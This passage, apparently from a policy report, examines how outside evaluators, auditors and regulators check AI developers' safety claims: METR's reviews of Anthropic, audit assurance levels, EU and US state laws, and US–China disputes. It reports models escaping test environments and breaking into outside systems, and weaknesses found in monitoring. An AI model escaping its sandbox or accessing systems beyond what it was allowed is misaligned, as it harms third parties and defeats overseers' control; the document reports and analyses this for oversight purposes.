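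The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. They could judge the reasoning and read passages withheld from the public, but they could not search the company's records for evidence the report had left out.

Examples that appeared only in the private version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public cannot examine these examples, but knows they mattered because Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review.

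Other work supports METR's doubts. METR's *Updates* page reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI. These tests do not show that any model had exploited the vulnerabilities.

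### An incident that Anthropic's own search missed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did.

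The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting material to share with METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

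This is good evidence that outside review can help, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing for it. But a few visitors could check very little by hand. Six people reading one transcript a minute would need nearly 13 working years to read all 9.2 million. A random sample would not have helped much either. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, a sample of 100,000 from the full 481 million would have had about one chance in 1,200 of including any of the four. Random checks work well on a training run in which 5% of the segments are false, but they are nearly useless for events this rare. Evaluators have to use automated searches, and if they use the developer's search tools or model, they also need to test whether those work.

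### Two reviews of AI research at Anthropic

METR has reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's risk reports, which covers the danger that AI could take over research and development and speed it up beyond human control. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed this part of the February report. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, as did the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a major field.

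Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review seems to have produced a correction, although one miscounted answer would hardly have changed the conclusion.

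In November METR published two more documents, this time after Anthropic had given it extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger is serious, so a disagreement about it matters even if both sides think the present risk is low.

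The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable because a description of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same.

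METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were clear, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and nobody outside the two organisations can check. As a partial remedy, METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

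In both of its reviews of the R&D argument and in its review on misalignment, METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk was low or very low. The risk may have been low, or METR may have been reluctant to contradict a company it depends on for access. A few months without a catastrophe cannot show which explanation is right. METR did say that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold, which is evidence against the second explanation. The terms on which METR works are also relevant to whether it was reluctant.

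### Who sets the terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

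OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | OpenAI's four agreements |
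|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | The internal risk report | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Material within an agreed scope |
| Can the company stop publication? | Yes, but it did not | No | No, but it can request a delay |
| What the company can redact | Anything, though it redacted nothing | Information in predefined categories | Confidential information |

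The new terms at Anthropic are better than the old ones, because a company with a veto can suppress a bad review without leaving a trace. But Anthropic decides which information belongs to the predefined categories, so it could redact more by reading those categories broadly. According to METR, Anthropic had a broader right over the two November documents and could redact any non-public information from them.

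Publication delays matter more for AI than they would for oil. If OpenAI asked an evaluator to wait three months before publishing a finding, it might appear after the company had replaced the model.

METR depends less on its clients for money than the engineers who audit oil reserves do. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and lists risk assessments among the work this will pay for. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, which presumably charges for its work.

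Anthropic and OpenAI entered these arrangements voluntarily, and either company could let its agreements lapse unless a law requires outside review. Canadian oil companies also choose and pay their outside engineers, but they are required to hire them.

### Critics and replies

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away, whereas a bank supervisor acts for a government.

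METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also acknowledges that the evaluators' need for good relations with the companies shaped their work, including which redactions they contested.

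SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports answers part of the complaint, but it does not give METR any power to make Anthropic act on a finding. SE Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published criticism that made things harder for Anthropic. Still, the case for treating METR as a substitute for a regulator is weak.

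Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so the practical choice is between showing that material to a few trusted outsiders and showing it to nobody. EconoTimes reports that the company also aims to suggest by 15 December 2026 how governments might back such evaluators, covering who funds them, what they may see and how they stay independent. Government backing could address the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

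Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in October that access is not enough if evaluators lack the right expertise or use methods so different that nobody can compare the results. Repeating a test may also require the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which developers guard closely.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Outsiders cannot tell from this exchange who is right. An evaluator who could interview staff and read records of past decisions would have a better chance of finding out, but a review limited to the finished report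 would probably miss a problem like this.

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed in January that outside auditors should check the safety and security claims of all leading developers, using non-public information. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Some of the authors therefore work for organisations that might do the auditing. They set out eight principles:

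| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Scope | Cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI |
| Whole organisation | Examine hardware and management as well as models, including models used only inside the company |
| Levels of assurance | State how much confidence the audit can support |
| Access | Let auditors see as much private information as that level needs, under secure conditions |
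| Continuous monitoring | Attach conditions to each finding, and withdraw it when they no longer hold |
| Independent experts | Disclose financial ties, standardise contracts, and impose waiting periods on people moving between auditors and developers |
| Rigour | Let auditors choose their own tests and criteria, and make the procedures repeatable where possible |
| Clarity | Publish the scope, conclusions and reasoning in a standard form |

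The principle of continuous monitoring would have helped readers of METR's October review. An auditor could state that a finding of low risk holds only for named models with particular safeguards, up to a certain level of capability. The finding would expire when the developer finished a stronger model.

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much an audit takes on trust:

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
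|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mostly assess particular systems | The best current practice; recommended for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
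| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company on anything significant | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review, which relied on one document from Anthropic, looks like AAL-1 at most. The employee-like access is a step towards AAL-2 because evaluators can compare the company's statements with its records. It would still fall short of AAL-2 if the evaluators saw only part of the company or had to leave some of the four kinds of risk to others with less access.

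AAL-4 is much more demanding, because a dishonest company could show its auditors a genuine set of records and hide a second set, or a second model. To rule that out, auditors would need something like a full accounting of a data centre's chip-hours, which nobody can yet carry out.

### Objections to auditing

Perhaps the most practical objection is that there are too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme, partnerships between organisations with different skills, and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. These measures would help, but the proposed waiting periods would temporarily exclude many of the people who best understand how companies train the most advanced models, because they have worked at those companies. A shorter wait would exclude fewer of them, but they would start auditing with stronger ties to former colleagues.

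Deep audits would also be expensive. The authors want to automate procedures where possible, and hope that insurers and government buyers will make an audit worth paying for. Insurers might offer cover only to developers that had passed one. But if the developer pays the auditor directly, the auditor has the same reason as an oil company's engineer to avoid a dispute. The authors call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

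They point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict contracts. An AI company could let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on its premises, or have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The second method depends on the quality of the summary, so an auditor would need some way to check what it left out.

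Auditors can also leak confidential information. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version of each audit and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Shell's outside directors might have learned of the doubtful reserves sooner under such a rule, because the managers responsible could not have edited the audits before the directors read them.

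Audits could also give false comfort. A company could accurately summarize the October review as "METR agrees that the risk is low" without mentioning METR's criticism of the evidence. Similarly, El Paso's investors had little idea what its engineers' "review" involved. Publishing the assurance level would at least show readers when auditors had relied mainly on the company's own information.

The paper also warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. It proposes a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to supervise accounting firms. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would discourage auditors from being too lenient. At present, an evaluator that annoys a developer risks losing its access.

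## What the EU, California and New York can demand from AI developers

A regulator with the right legal powers can demand access that an outside evaluator such as METR gets only with the developer's agreement. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI developers, test their models and fine them for misleading answers. California has required the largest developers to publish safety documents since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. There is no comparable federal law, but the US government has forced one developer to withdraw its best models.

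### What developers must tell the EU

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add a smaller model with similar capabilities or impact. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. If a developer undercounts its compute and doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model itself if it learns that the model qualifies.

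Developers have had these duties since August 2025. Most leading developers meet them by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed commitments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Meta had not signed when Christoph (2026) wrote *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so it had to show its compliance another way.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. The public gets a summary at most, with commercially sensitive details removed.

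The Model Report also has to include the relevant test results, the scoring method and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. If a faulty tool spoiled 10% of a model's attempts and made it look less dangerous, five random examples would have a 41% chance of including at least one spoiled attempt, compared with 99.5% for fifty examples. The developer has to supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one.

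Developers that sign the Code must normally have independent outsiders test the model as well. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed the full risk assessment, or that was on the market before the Code.
- The developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but still makes that decision itself. The Code's definition of independence rules out any financial dependence on the developer, though it lets the developer choose the evaluator.

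If a developer has reason to think its safety argument no longer holds, it must update the Model Report and explain what changed and why. It must normally send an update on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer gives its explanation to the regulator, whereas Canadian oil companies explain their revisions to investors.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved, so a developer that never searches its records may never have to report one. Anthropic, for example, learned in August 2026 that one of its models had carried out a break-in in January. If the rule applied, the five days would have started in August.

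### How the Commission can check the answers

Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If this information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

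*Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot record the testers' questions, which would help keep them private.

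The regulation's test of independence could exclude some of the best-qualified people. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such agreements do not automatically disqualify an organisation, but they may make the evaluators with the most experience inside AI companies look less independent.

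These powers are better suited to checking benchmark scores than compute totals. Experts can rerun a benchmark if they have the weights and a description of the original test. To check a compute total, they would want records of chip-hours from somebody other than the developer. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer for its bills and logs, but a dishonest developer could alter them, and the article doesn't cover requests to the cloud company that billed it. The computers that host a finished model may also be in a different data centre from the ones that trained it.

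Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules and to refusing access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to supply information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.) The Commission can impose these fines for negligence, without proving that the developer lied.

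The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount.

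### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 developers had received requests, TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The questions covered safety, security and copyright.

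The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

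*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that many of the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, while a model that escapes from a test may be a version that nobody can buy. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU. If the Act does not apply to models before their release, the Commission may have little power over some of the most dangerous ones.

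On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It does not appear to have fined a developer or used its power to test a model. This is not unusually slow, since the Commission's early cases under its law on online platforms produced no fines in their first year, as Christoph points out. The Commission also describes discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

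But if the Commission only asks questions, it has to rely on the developers' answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute and test results.

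### California and New York

California's law, *SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would exceed the European threshold but not California's. Most duties apply only to developers that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

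These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and review it every year. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

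Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins by Anthropic's models may not have qualified unless they met another part of the definition. The European Code explicitly counts serious cyberattacks as incidents.

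SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Inflated scores on a mathematics test would probably fall outside the ban, though laws against misleading customers might apply. An understated compute total might also fall outside the ban, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish that total.

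California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a European maximum of 3%. Shell paid $120 million in the United States for misreporting its reserves. A developer might care more about the publicity than about California's penalty.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter in one respect, because it required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to the firm's *NY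 Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York appears to have dropped the yearly audit, the part of its law that most resembled Canada's compulsory review of oil reserves.

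New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also created an office that can write further rules, within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office might use that power to ask developers for more evidence, but it has not yet had the chance. Penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

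| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| What developers report | Crossing the threshold; under the Code, full Model Reports and serious incidents | Frameworks, model reports, internal-use risks, critical incidents | Frameworks, model reports, critical incidents |
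| To whom | AI Office, with summaries for the public | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the Department of Financial Services |
| Who checks | AI Office or experts it appoints; under the Code, outside evaluators with exceptions | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | A new state office and the Attorney General |
| Cost of a false statement | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
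| Must developers correct past figures? | Under the Code, they update the Model Report if its safety argument weakens | No general duty | No general duty |

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish corrections the way an oil company restates its reserves. In California, a developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. But if it discovers that a test score in last year's model report was wrong, it has no specific duty to announce the error. Repeating the score after discovering the error might count as a false statement if the score concerned catastrophic risk.

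### Who would do the checking

The AI Office has the widest powers but few staff to use them. Christoph describes its unit for the most advanced models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. A report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

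SB 53 does not create a team of technical inspectors. The Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for and responds to disasters, and the Attorney General's staff are mainly lawyers. California does not seem to have announced any penalties in SB 53's first eleven months, but with so few people to look for violations, the lack of penalties is weak evidence that developers are complying. New York's new office could hire specialists, but it was still unnamed when the law firm Davis Polk described it.

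Even a small team of reviewers can be useful. Alberta's securities regulator began reviewing oil reserves with one engineer and one geologist, who found serious mistakes because they could demand the data behind a company's estimate. The EU's AI Office has similar authority, but California would usually have to open a legal investigation to see more than a developer chose to send.

### Protection for whistleblowers

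Regulators with few inspectors depend heavily on employees willing to report problems. Shell's internal auditor thought he would have lost his job if he had been more forceful about the reserves.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must tell directors about reports at least every quarter, a requirement that could have helped Shell's outside directors.

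The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps records of chip use and notices a false compute total might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's amended act apparently relies on that state's general labour law for whistleblower protection.

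Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the AI Office has opened a reporting tool for them. The Code of Practice mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as an example of a healthy safety culture, alongside measures such as anonymous staff surveys, rather than as a separate duty.

### The US government's unpublished framework

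An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

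The episode suggests that the US government can act faster than the Commission. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs, what result would delay a model, or whether it treats all developers alike, so they can learn very little from an approval about whether a developer's safety claims are true.

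Congress could replace the framework with a law. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A single violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, far more than under either state law.

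### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

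David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. If outside testing and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. Anthropic already has METR staff in its offices, so it would have less to change than a rival without them.

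A revenue threshold like California's would answer much of this objection by exempting the smaller company. The waiting period would also restrict the developers with the strongest models most. The power to block training is harder to defend against this objection, since a company that had already trained a powerful model could benefit if the government stopped others from catching up.

Who appoints the evaluators would largely determine whether the plan produces better checks than the voluntary agreements. If each developer still chose its own evaluators, a law could stop a developer from refusing all of them, but the developer could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

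## Secrecy between states and proposals for international checks on AI

Amodei's plan would bind developers in the United States, but some of their strongest competitors are in China, where American regulators cannot demand documents or visit data centres. Chinese regulators face the same limits in the United States, so for information about AI development in the other country, each government depends on the other's announcements, its own intelligence agencies, and what anyone can see from outside.

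### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, in this case training their models on the answers of American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies' advisory, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have taken "billions of tokens" from models such as Claude and GPT since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the requests. They also say that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

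Billions of tokens is not much training data. Ten billion would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3. But a small amount of good data can be valuable for fine-tuning. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. We therefore can't tell from the number of tokens whether distillation was central to the companies' progress or a minor help.

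The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies describe copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They may have given the wrong period. The inconsistency does not refute the accusation, but the entry on DeepSeek contains no account records that would let a reader work out what happened.

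The Chinese government rejects the accusation and defends distillation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because distillation can be common without having happened on the alleged scale. But neither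 ministry offered evidence of how the six companies had trained their models.

Officials from the two countries had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters.

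The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, including an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also used American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). These documents establish that some Chinese teams distil American models, but not how much the six companies took. The government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

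| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies took billions of tokens | US agencies | American companies' account logs |
| The Chinese government probably knew | US agencies | Intelligence, or internal Chinese records |
| Distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up | An unnamed US official | Training data, and versions of the models trained without it |
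| China's progress comes from self-reliance | Chinese foreign ministry | The same training data and versions |

Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A neutral expert could settle part of this dispute by comparing the American logs with the Chinese training data. But both sides would have to hand over records they consider secret, and doing so might reveal how the American companies detect suspicious accounts.

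### What the presidents agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from both governments, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither sentence defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, so it is unclear whether that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have counted.

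Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

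Outsiders could hardly tell whether an army was keeping a promise to involve a human in every targeting decision. An officer who approves 120 targets chosen by AI in an hour is involved in every decision, but spends an average of only 30 seconds on each.

### What satellites, power lines and chip sales reveal

Large data centres are much easier to observe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre has to be before outsiders are likely to miss it. A site with 10,000 GPUs (the type of chip that runs most AI), each as fast as Nvidia's H100, draws about 10 megawatts. It needs rows of cooling towers that would look out of place beside an ordinary building of its size, about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

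The table below also shows how long each site would need for training runs of three sizes, assuming its chips achieve 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak speed. The sizes are limits from proposals for international agreements.

| Chips | Visible from a satellite? | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
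| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | No distinctive features | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

A data centre that satellites could easily miss could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in only ten months. An agreement that banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP would be easier to police, because a violator would need either a very large site or a very long time.

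The 10,000-chip detection limit is uncertain because it relies on one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Nobody knows exactly how many large data centres exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, given with 70% confidence, of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. The researchers who made the estimate thought it was probably too low because it missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. An agency that had located 300 of these data centres in 2023 might have been missing anywhere from 35 to more than 1,000.

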